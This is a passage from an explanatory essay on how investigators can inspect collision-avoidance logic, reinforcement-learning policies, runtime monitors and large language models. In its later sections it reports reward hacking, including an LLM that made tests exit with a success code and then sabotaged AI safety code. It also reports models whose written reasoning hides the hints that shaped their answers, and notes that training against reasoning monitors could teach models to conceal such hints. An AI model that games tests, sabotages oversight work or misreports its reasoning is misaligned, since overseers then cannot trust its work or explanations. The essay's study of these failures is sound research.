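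An army helicopter and a regional jet collided at about 300 feet near Washington, DC, on 29 January 2025. The jet's traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) warned its crew of traffic about 19 seconds before impact but gave no instruction to climb or descend, because a written rule blocks such instructions below about 1,000 feet. Engineers chose that limit decades ago, when the equipment couldn't tell an aircraft in the air from one waiting on the runway. The limit stayed the same after transponders improved.

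ACAS Xa has the same limit, which its designers kept so that crews wouldn't have to learn a new one. NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a presentation by the US accident investigation board, concludes that the limit could be lower for ACAS Xa. The rule was short and readable, but people reconsidered it only after a fatal accident. Optimising the rest of the logic didn't correct the rule, because engineers had imposed it from outside and the optimiser could not change it.

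The board has recommended making ACAS X compulsory. A House bill would require aircraft that must now carry TCAS to upgrade to ACAS Xa, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's summary (2026). The Senate passed a different bill. Negotiators agreed on a combined version in December 2026, according to *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026). The combined bill would require aircraft to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts, which ACAS X needs.

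### Comparing the table with a proof

Coverage tests like those DO-178C requires reveal very little about ACAS X, because its important decisions come from numbers in a table, which the code mostly just looks up. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) call such methods "hopelessly insufficient" for ACAS X in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They worked with the FAA's development team and tried to establish mathematically when the system's advice was safe.

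The researchers began with geometry and ignored the table. They counted it as a near collision if another aircraft entered a flat cylinder around the first, with a radius of 500 feet and extending 100 feet above and below. For an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", they worked out every path the aircraft could take while obeying it, and so everywhere the cylinder could reach. An intruder that stays outside all those places is safe. They expressed this safe region as formulas that work for any speed and any distance.

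In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues then proved, with a program that checks each step, that no near collision can occur as long as every instruction satisfies the formulas. The theorem covers infinitely many situations, including ones in which the instructions change during the encounter. It assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the pilot obeys within a fixed time.

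Finally, they compared the table with the formulas at 648,591,384,375 points, which covered every combination of grid values in the version they examined. With a three-second pilot delay, at 97.7% of the points either the table's advice was safe or no instruction would have guaranteed safety. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice failed the safety test but a different instruction would have passed.

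One of these counterexamples is simple enough to check by hand. An aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute (50 feet per second), and an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so one will be directly above the other in about 22 seconds. If both keep their vertical speeds, the first aircraft will have climbed 1,111 feet by then, and the intruder will have descended to 89 feet above the first aircraft's starting altitude, safely more than 1,000 feet below it. But the table advised the pilot not to climb. A pilot who levelled off at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity would stop climbing after about 155 feet, and the intruder would pass only 66 feet below.

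In this case, the advice would have created the danger it was meant to prevent. The researchers traced the fault mainly to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and the designers began improving that estimate. Most people would probably have approved of the written rule "do not climb when an aircraft is descending towards you from above".

Not all of the 15 billion points would lead to accidents, because the proof assumes that the pilot follows each instruction indefinitely, while ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. It also sometimes deliberately delays an alert that may prove unnecessary. In an earlier comparison of 4.5 million head-on situations, Jeannin and colleagues found 32,782 in which a safer instruction existed, and the ACAS X team had already discovered some of the same problems through simulation. The proof was therefore most useful for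 finding suspicious cases, which engineers then had to examine.

The 97.7% also needs caution because the comparison covered only the points on the grid. When an aircraft is between points, ACAS X blends the neighbouring values and can choose an instruction that is best at none of those points. The researchers also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes during flight for nearby ground and for coordination with other aircraft. The model doesn't cover an intruder with its own collision-avoidance system, so the proof doesn't apply to the situation at Überlingen.

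Even with these gaps, this check was more thorough than any that researchers had managed for the hand-written logic. The same paper mentions an earlier proof about TCAS, which John Lygeros and Nancy Lynch did by hand. They assumed that the system had already told one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, but an inspector would also want to know whether it does so.

### Neural networks for the drone version

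An early version of the table used by ACAS Xu, which tells drones to turn left or right, took up about 2 gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the table, which reduced the storage by a factor of about 1,000. In simulations, the networks performed about as well as the table.

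After the change, an inspector could no longer go through the table's entries one by one. The network calculates its scores from the exact distance, angles and speeds, so the inspector needs a way to reason about whole ranges of inputs at once.

Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) presented a method for checking neural networks in their paper *Reluplex*. They examined 45 networks, each with 300 internal units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Knowing which units pass on a positive number reduces the whole network to a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve.

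A network with two units shows how such a proof works. Suppose one unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the other outputs 1 − x when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two results. If x is below 0, the total is 1 − x, which is more than 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the total is x + (1 − x), which is exactly 1. If x is above 1, the total is x. These three cases cover every value of x, so they prove that the output is never less than 1 without any need to test the network.

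With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids most of them by treating a unit's two possibilities separately only when it has to. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that one network always advises a sharp right turn when an intruder is nearby and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of position and speed. They also found an input that violated another property, and some checks ran out of time. A single proof could take more than a day. Verification programs have since become much faster and now settle nearly all the checks on these networks within minutes.

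A proof about one piece of advice doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other. A drone might turn right, receive new advice a second later and turn back into danger, even though each instruction looked sensible by itself. To rule this out, researchers have to analyse the network together with the aircraft's motion.

In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer checked whether simpler networks modelled on ACAS X could allow collisions. They calculated limits on what each network could advise in every small region of space, then traced all the positions the aircraft could reach. They proved some of the networks safe under restrictive assumptions about how the aircraft moved, but found possible collisions when they relaxed those assumptions.

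In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran applied a related method to the early ACAS Xu networks. They worked backwards from collisions to find encounters that led to them. Even when they assumed perfect sensors, drones that obeyed at once and intruders that flew straight, the networks allowed some collisions. By then researchers had been proving properties of these networks for five years. Their proofs were correct, but the properties they proved were narrower than whether the drone would avoid a collision.

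In 2024 Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer combined the two lines of work. They used safe regions, like those Platzer had helped to prove for the ACAS X table, as the specification for a neural network that gives vertical advice, and then checked whether the network always stayed within them. In some scenarios they proved that it would avoid near collisions for an unlimited time. In others they listed all the regions where it could fail. These results give an inspector about as much as analysis of a model can provide, but they don't show whether real aircraft and pilots behave as the model assumes.

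### What an investigator could examine

Kochenderfer and colleagues foresaw in 2010 that engineers might not be able to understand the finished logic directly. Engineers would then have to base their confidence on the method that generated it, as well as on simulations and flight tests. An investigator of an ACAS X accident would therefore have different material to examine than if the system followed written rules.

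An investigator would check the costs first, because they reflect what the designers were trying to achieve. Recalculating the scores from the recorded sensor data could show a cost of 0.1 for levelling off and 0.8 for silence. These scores explain the choice faithfully, but they aren't very informative until the investigator asks why an alert was given one hundredth of the cost of a near collision, and who agreed to that. Part of the answer may be that the results looked good, since the team repeatedly adjusted the system after experts reviewed its behaviour in simulations. But doctors would defend Tandem's threshold of 80 in much the same way.

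The model should be checked next, as it probably contains the most serious errors, if there are any. If it assumed that pilots obey more often than they do, the computer would optimise its advice for the wrong behaviour. Engineers can compare this assumption with radar records, which is easier than reconstructing the purpose of a forgotten rule. They can also check the advice against the safe regions, which the researchers derived without the designers' probability model and which may therefore reveal errors that a test based on that model could miss.

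Regulators have also become more specific about what counts as failure. According to Maggard, the FAA's equipment orders for TCAS II listed only the loss of the system. The order for ACAS Xa adds false, incorrect and missing instructions, and classifies the last two as hazardous. Software that could cause an incorrect or missing instruction without warning the crew must meet level B of DO-178C. These requirements describe what the system must not do, so they apply equally to advice from rules or from a table.

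ACAS X is easy to correct in one respect, because engineers can change a cost or the model, calculate a new table and load it without rewriting the program. But a small change to the cost of an alert could alter the advice in a great many situations, so the engineers would have to repeat the simulations and the comparison with the safe regions. Engineers correcting TCAS II also had to search for side effects, but without a list of all the situations to check.

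Optimised collision avoidance can be checked largely because the problem is unusually well defined. A few numbers describe most encounters between two aircraft, the laws of motion are well known, and everyone agrees that aircraft should not come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Insulin control also has few inputs, and doctors broadly agree on which glucose levels are dangerous, but a patient's response to insulin is much harder to model than an aircraft's response to its controls. For an LLM answering a parent's question about a sick child, nobody has written down a set of states or a formula for a safe answer, so there is nothing comparable to verify by proof.

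## What can be inspected in a reinforcement-learning agent

The calculation behind ACAS X needs a good mathematical description of the task, and for many tasks nobody can write one. A reinforcement-learning agent instead learns a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. An investigator can't check that policy by repeating a single calculation, but can still examine much of what went into it.

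### What an inspector can open

Training searches for the policy with the highest value of

J(π) = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …]

Here π is the policy, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards the agent receives at each step. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the expected value, the average over random factors such as what a patient eats or sensor noise.

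Anyone can read the reward function and γ, which shows how much weight later rewards get. In Fox's insulin controller, γ is 0.99 and each step lasts five minutes, so a reward an hour ahead counts 89% as much as one now (0.99¹²), and a reward a day ahead counts about 6% as much (0.99²⁸⁸). This is probably fine for insulin, which acts over hours, but it would be a strange choice for a drug that slowly damages the kidneys.

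An inspector can also examine the training environment. If it is a simulator, the inspector can read its code and check, for example, whether any of Fox's 30 simulated patients ever exercised or fell ill. Developers can log what the agent observed and did, and replay the same observations later. The policy usually cannot be inspected, because it is usually a neural network.

### When the reward is a poor guide to behaviour

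In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Someone reading the reward could explain this behaviour afterwards, but to predict it they would also have had to think of the lagoon.

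An agent can also go wrong when the reward is right. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin. An inspector could have found this problem in the training levels, and moving the coin in a small share of them made the failure much rarer. But the inspector would have had to suspect that the coin's position mattered, and a realistic environment has thousands of such regularities.

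In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave an LLM documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The LLM learned to cheat, for example by making a test program exit early with the code that signals success. It then misbehaved in situations unrelated to the tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In another version of the training, they added a line to the instructions saying that cheating was acceptable there. The LLM still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The reward was the same in both versions, so nobody could have predicted this difference by inspecting the reward.

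### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the standard approach is to aim for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and start vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. This amounts to a readable rule, but doctors increasingly doubt that one target suits every patient.

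In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to learn better sepsis treatment from hospital records. They developed their system on 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one American teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. For each patient, they used up to 72 hours of data on 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, divided into four-hour steps.

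A clustering algorithm sorted these snapshots of patients into 750 groups, which became the states. The 25 possible actions combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The researchers estimated from the records how often each action led from one state to another. They then used policy iteration, which calculates how good the current policy is in every state, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

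The resulting policy is a table rather than a neural network, and anyone can print it. Each of its 750 rows recommends one of 25 treatments. But suppose that row 412 recommends a little fluid and a lot of vasopressor. To judge whether that is sensible, a doctor has to know which patients belong in row 412, and the only available description is that they are close to a certain point in a space of 48 measurements. To show that the advice was interpretable, Komorowski and colleagues fitted a second model, which suggested that the recommendations depended mainly on sensible clinical measurements. Rudin warns against this kind of after-the-fact explanation.

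The researchers couldn't let an untested program treat patients, so they estimated its performance from patients whom doctors had already treated. The method, weighted importance sampling, gives each patient a weight:

w = product over all steps of (probability that the program would choose the treatment given ÷ probability that doctors would choose it)

It then takes a weighted average of the patients' outcomes. If the program is certain to choose a treatment that doctors choose half the time, the ratio is 2, so a patient who received the recommended treatment at three such steps counts eight times (2 × 2 × 2). A patient who received a different treatment even once counts for almost nothing.

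On this measure the program's policy scored 84.5 and the doctors' 56.9. If a share s of patients survive, the average reward is 200s − 100, so these scores correspond to survival rates of about 92% and 78%. (Allowing for discounting would make both rates higher.) The program's policy would therefore reduce deaths by almost two-thirds, which is hard to believe because, according to the same paper, every attempt to reduce sepsis deaths with a new treatment had failed for 10 to 15 years.

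The most likely explanation is the evaluation method. A patient followed for 72 hours has 18 steps. If doctors had a 50% chance of agreeing with the program at each step, independently of the other steps, they would agree with it throughout for only one patient in 262,144, and the test set had 79,073 patients. Real agreement isn't independent, because doctors and the program may agree at every step for a patient who needs little treatment. The estimate then depends heavily on such patients. Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2018, using sepsis as an example, that such estimates can depend on very few people.

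Komorowski and colleagues also report that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. But doctors give unusual doses to patients who are unusually ill, sometimes for reasons that no database records. Those patients would die more often whatever the program recommended. The pneumonia network's error about asthma had a similar cause.

Another weakness is that the researchers built 500 models and kept the one with the best result, which favours models that did well by chance. Testing the chosen model at other hospitals partly guards against this, but one database recorded deaths within 90 days and the other recorded deaths in hospital. Some of the laboratory results would also not have been available in time to guide treatment.

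Within four months, Jeter et al. (2019) challenged the work in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, complaining that machine learning in healthcare had faced "relatively little oversight". Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) responded to reviews of the system with a more detailed account in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) still saw a "severe evaluation challenge" for the whole field, because doctors don't understand sepsis well enough to say what good treatment looks like.

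In 2022 Paul Festor and members of the original team listed four hazardous situations in sepsis treatment and checked what the program recommended in each. It made fewer hazardous recommendations than doctors in three of them, with no clear difference in the fourth, and changing the reward improved it further. This is useful evidence about known dangers, but it too came from old records. Komorowski and colleagues said from the start that the system needed clinical trials, and no published trial appears to show whether patients do better when doctors follow its advice.

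### Learning after approval

The AI Clinician's table stopped changing when its training ended, but other systems keep learning in use. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *Autonomous Systems and Safety*, considers this the main obstacle to certifying AI. Safety certification assumes that the approved system will never change. A system that learns changes its behaviour by definition, so its certificate no longer applies once it has learned anything, which is why aircraft autopilots don't learn.

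A reader commented under Winfield's post that an aircraft doesn't have to learn in flight. Developers can freeze the policy, test it and release it, then use data from the field to train the next version and get that version approved. Winfield agreed that this solves the problem of learning, but pointed out that the frozen network is still a black box.

The reply is right about most systems in use, since their developers train them before release and update them in batches. But the frozen insulin policies that Kwon and colleagues tested often failed on new patients, and a pump that kept learning might adapt to the person wearing it. The manufacturer would then have thousands of slightly different, untested programs on the market, and after an accident an investigator would need the pump's exact weights from that minute. A safer compromise would be to let the pump adjust one or two settings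 within a range that the manufacturer had tested in advance.

How often a developer can realistically update a frozen policy depends on how much of the safety evidence has to be redone each time. Re-approval takes less work if engineers can quickly prove properties of the new policy, or if the evidence doesn't depend on the policy at all. The European aviation regulator, EASA (2026), now covers reinforcement learning in its draft guidance.

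### Turning a policy into a decision tree

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) replace the network with a decision tree, which makes quick proofs possible. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, and each path through them ends in an action.

The obvious way to get such a tree is to record the network playing and fit a tree to its choices. But the tree will make small mistakes, and these lead it into situations that the network never got into, for which there are no examples to copy. Bastani's method, VIPER, deals with this by letting the tree play:

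1. The current tree plays several games. In the first round, the network plays instead.
2. For every situation that came up, the program records what the network would have done.
3. It adds these examples to its collection, then draws a sample in which the important situations appear more often.
4. It fits a new tree to the sample and starts again.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. A situation's importance is the network's expected total reward from there, minus its expected total after the worst possible move. Suppose that in Pong the ball is about to pass the paddle, and the wrong move would lose one point. When the ball is far away, the wrong move might lose 0.01 points on average. VIPER would sample the first situation 100 times as often as the second. This keeps trees small because they don't have to copy choices that hardly matter. To play Atari Pong perfectly,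 VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and endings), while an older method that treats all mistakes equally needed 7,967.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 (perfect) | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 (perfect) | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (perfect) | 21 |
| Running with simulated legs | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

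The simplified version of Pong shows how the tree can be checked and corrected. The network had a perfect record over 50 games, and the tree also played perfectly. The researchers then used a proof program to search for a starting position from which the tree could lose, and it found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. By examining this case, they found a region where the tree made a clearly bad choice, and they corrected it by adding one question at the top of the tree. The proof program then confirmed that the corrected tree could never lose if the ball started in the upper half of the screen and moved above a minimum speed. Each check took less than five seconds.

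XCON's maintainers could change a rule easily enough, but they couldn't prove that the system had no other way to fail after the change.

The proof applies only to the tree. The original network did not fail in that position, but Bastani and colleagues say they cannot know whether it fails in others. A company that wants to rely on the proof therefore has to deploy the tree instead of the network. If it does, Rudin's objection to explanations that imitate a black box no longer applies, because the tree makes the decisions.

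For harder tasks, though, people may not be able to follow the tree. A tree with 769 nodes has 384 questions, and the one for running has nearly 4,900. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nobody can work through a deep tree in their head, even though anyone can list the questions behind a single decision. Some of this size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the extracted tree will perform badly if no tree can imitate the network well.

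The questions also have to refer to specific quantities. The Pong network took pixels as input, but the researchers gave the tree numbers they had already extracted from the picture, such as the ball's position and speed. A car or a drone would probably need another neural network to extract such numbers from its camera images, and a proof about the tree would not show that those numbers are right.

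A tree can also inherit faults from the reward. In one version of the pole task, the network and the tree both scored a perfect 200, but neither was stable, so the pole wouldn't reliably settle upright. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, so a swaying pole earned as much as a still one. To get a stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to copy a conventional controller instead of the trained network.

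### Shields and runtime monitors

A shield limits what an agent can do but leaves its policy as unreadable as before. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build one automatically. Engineers supply a safety rule in formal logic and a simplified model of the environment. A program then works out which actions could lead to a violation, and the shield stops the agent from taking them.

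Suppose an agent controls a valve on a water tank that holds 100 litres. The valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The tank could gain 6 litres before the agent could close the valve, so the shield, which blocks unsafe actions, must prevent the agent from opening it when the tank holds more than 94 litres. The shield doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so developers can keep the same shield when they retrain the agent. In most of the published experiments, agents learned better with a shield than without one.

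A shield requires someone to know which actions are unsafe in which situations. This was easy for the tank, but Kwon's shield for insulin had to forecast glucose with a learned model, so its protection was weaker.

### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The most demanding public test of this approach involves the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In December 2022, AI agents from four organisations flew it against simulated opponents for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A programme statement reprinted by SpaceWar noted some differences between the flights and the simulations.

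According to The Air Current, the system that protects the aircraft from its experimental software dates from the late 1990s, and engineers did not change it when they installed the AI. It monitors more than 200 limits. If the jet approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the agent, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots", but the school classed every flight as low risk.

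The team could therefore change the agents quickly. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory also stresses that researchers could apply lessons within a single test period. This pace would have been reckless if safety had depended on evidence about each version of an agent.

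In September 2023 an AI agent fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Two jets closing head-on at that speed would cover the distance in about 1.1 seconds, while the collision-avoidance system TCAS allows pilots five seconds to react. So a human with an off switch could not have been the main protection at that moment. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never used the switch during the dogfights but doesn't mention how often the automatic trips intervened. Even 21 flights without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 13% per flight.

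A safety trip is abrupt, and it ends the experiment. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler runtime monitor on the same aircraft. Their program, Guardrails, always has a backup manoeuvre ready, a level 180-degree turn. It calculates where that turn would take the aircraft from its current position and how close it would come to breaking any limit. It uses the smallest margin, h, to decide how much control to take:

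λ = e^(−βh)

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command

The constant β sets how late the monitor steps in. When h is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot is in control, and when h reaches 0, λ is 1 and the monitor is in control. For example, suppose the pilot is rolling towards forbidden airspace at 60 degrees per second and the backup would roll away at 20. With λ at 0.5, the aircraft still rolls towards the airspace at 20 degrees per second, but with λ at 0.9 it rolls away at 12.

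In September 2024, pilots tried to break through the limits in 14 tests. Guardrails kept the aircraft above its minimum altitude and out of the forbidden airspace, but let the force on the pilot exceed the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The mathematical guarantee holds for a simplified aircraft, a single point flying without wind whose controls never overshoot. The real controls did overshoot, and an extra margin would fix this problem. The jet also bobbed up and down near an altitude limit while the pilot pushed against it, which the designers accepted because they wanted the pilot to keep some control.

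All 14 tests involved a human pilot, so they don't show how well the monitor works with a learned agent, which might push against a limit in ways no pilot would. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired a related monitor with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Air Force flew the jet with an outside developer's agent and tested new safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within set limits. It gives no figures for how well the rules worked.

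Other flights that month addressed a gap that *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had pointed out: the X-62A's tests didn't include real sensors or uncooperative opponents. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that agents have used live data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts in eight flights. Neither account explains how the developers trained these agents. In July DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a converted standard F-16, with a pilot on board who can switch between human and AI control.

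### What the limits leave out

The X-62A's 200 limits protect the aircraft, but an agent could stay within all of them and still intercept the wrong aircraft. A shield could prevent that only if engineers defined "the wrong aircraft" in terms of sensor readings, which is much harder than defining a minimum altitude.

A monitor also depends on accurate inputs. If the altitude reading were 1,000 feet too high, the monitor would enforce a floor 1,000 feet too low. In much the same way, conventional software on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on false readings from a single faulty sensor.

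The monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. The X-62A can level off and hand over to a pilot, but DARPA intends this research to lead to teams of uncrewed aircraft, which have no pilot on board to take over. An insulin pump can stop for a while. In sepsis there may be no safe default, because both withholding vasopressors and giving too much can kill a patient. A shield for the AI Clinician could rule out the doses that every doctor considers dangerous, as Festor's four hazards begin to do. Doctors disagree about the right dose between those extremes, which is why the researchers wanted a machine to learn it.

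## Whether explanations of large language models can be relied on

Unlike the AI Clinician and the X-62A's agents, an LLM produces reasons for its answers whenever someone asks, and many current models generate pages of reasoning before they answer. These reasons would be very useful to an investigator if they described what actually produced the answer. Researchers have tested whether they do, and the results vary a great deal with the model and the task.

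### What an investigator can examine

Suppose a hospital's LLM assistant tells a parent to give a diabetic child more insulin, and the child's glucose then falls dangerously low. An investigator could ask for six kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Which version of the model ran, and a way to run it again | Why it gave this answer |
| Instructions | What the hospital and the provider told the model to do | Whether the model complied |
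| Sources consulted | Which guidelines and patient records the model retrieved | Whether the answer depended on them |
| Written reasoning | The steps the model wrote down before answering | Whether those steps produced the answer |
| Actions taken | Which messages, orders or settings the model sent or changed | Why it did so |
| Internal features | Some of the concepts active in the network | Most of the rest of the computation |

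The record of actions is the most reliable of these, because the systems that carry out an order usually keep their own logs. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) also call for tamper-evident logs, numbered versions of every policy the system follows, and a record of each change to its stored memory.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that a document cited by a model can make a conclusion seem authoritative even when the text doesn't support it. An investigator can catch this by reading the cited passage. It is harder to find out whether the model would have given the same answer without the document. Many providers also keep their models' weights secret, so an outside investigator may have only text to work with.

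### Planted hints

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether this text is faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. One type cited an expert's opinion, and another put the supposed answer in data attached to the question. If the hint made a model switch to the hinted option, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

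*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when models had used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is honest.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its changed answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%, the highest. The rate had no clear link to model size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 53.9% of those presented as a professor's opinion. The lower rate for a professor's opinion is worrying for medicine, where a referral letter often includes what a senior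 doctor suspects.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure faithfulness. On the same 10,276 cases, one LLM judge rated 69.7% faithful, while a method that began with keyword searches rated 82.6% faithful. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Chen's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, or the provider had changed the model in the meantime. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, in which case the model had no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

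Using a rough keyword search, Young also found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to it in 93% of its chains and none of its answers. A hospital that kept only the answers in its records would lose most of this evidence.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

An LLM can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces its next word. For a longer calculation, it has to write out intermediate steps and build on them. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, should therefore be more trustworthy for hard problems, and they found support for this in Google's Gemini models.

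In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Simple hints stated the answer, while hard hints gave a rule, such as a calculation, from which the model had to work it out. All the models followed simple hints, often without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 did this the most. It chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer when there was no hint. With hard hints, the gap shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and to about zero for most of the others. Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hard hints, but almost always acknowledged doing so.

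An LLM's written reasoning deserves more trust when the decision is complicated, but many dangerous decisions are simple. Deciding whether a glucose reading of 85 and falling calls for less insulin takes hardly any calculation, so whatever an LLM writes about that decision may have played no part in it. Working out how much insulin from three earlier doses is still active takes more calculation, so the model is more likely to have relied on the reasoning it wrote.

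The experiment doesn't show why the models ignored so many of the hard hints. The models may have been unable to decode the hints, or less inclined to use them once they had to reason in writing. Dhoot and colleagues also caution that models could stop acknowledging hints if developers trained them against a program that monitors their reasoning.

Training can make a model's explanations more or less faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to follow the hints, including the wrong ones, but rarely mentioned them. Four modified training methods made it mention the hints much more often.

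Dhoot and colleagues also tested successive versions of OLMo-3, whose developers publish the model at each stage of training. After training on example answers, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the hinted one, and wrote that it was choosing the hinted answer anyway. After the next stage, which trained it to produce preferred answers, it followed hints less often. When it did follow one, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. A provider could therefore make a model's explanations less faithful while trying only to improve its answers.

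### Tracing how a model adds

Researchers can also look for the causes of an answer inside the network. The units of an LLM are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built a stand-in for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The stand-in has 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a sum that ends in 5. The researchers then traced how these features influenced one another to produce a particular answer.

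When the model added 36 and 59, the trace showed two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get "about 92". The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and the two results together gave 95.

The researchers asked the model how it had got this answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The trace for this conversation showed the same two routes as before. The model's explanation probably differed from the trace because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to add in a separate process that involved no explanations.

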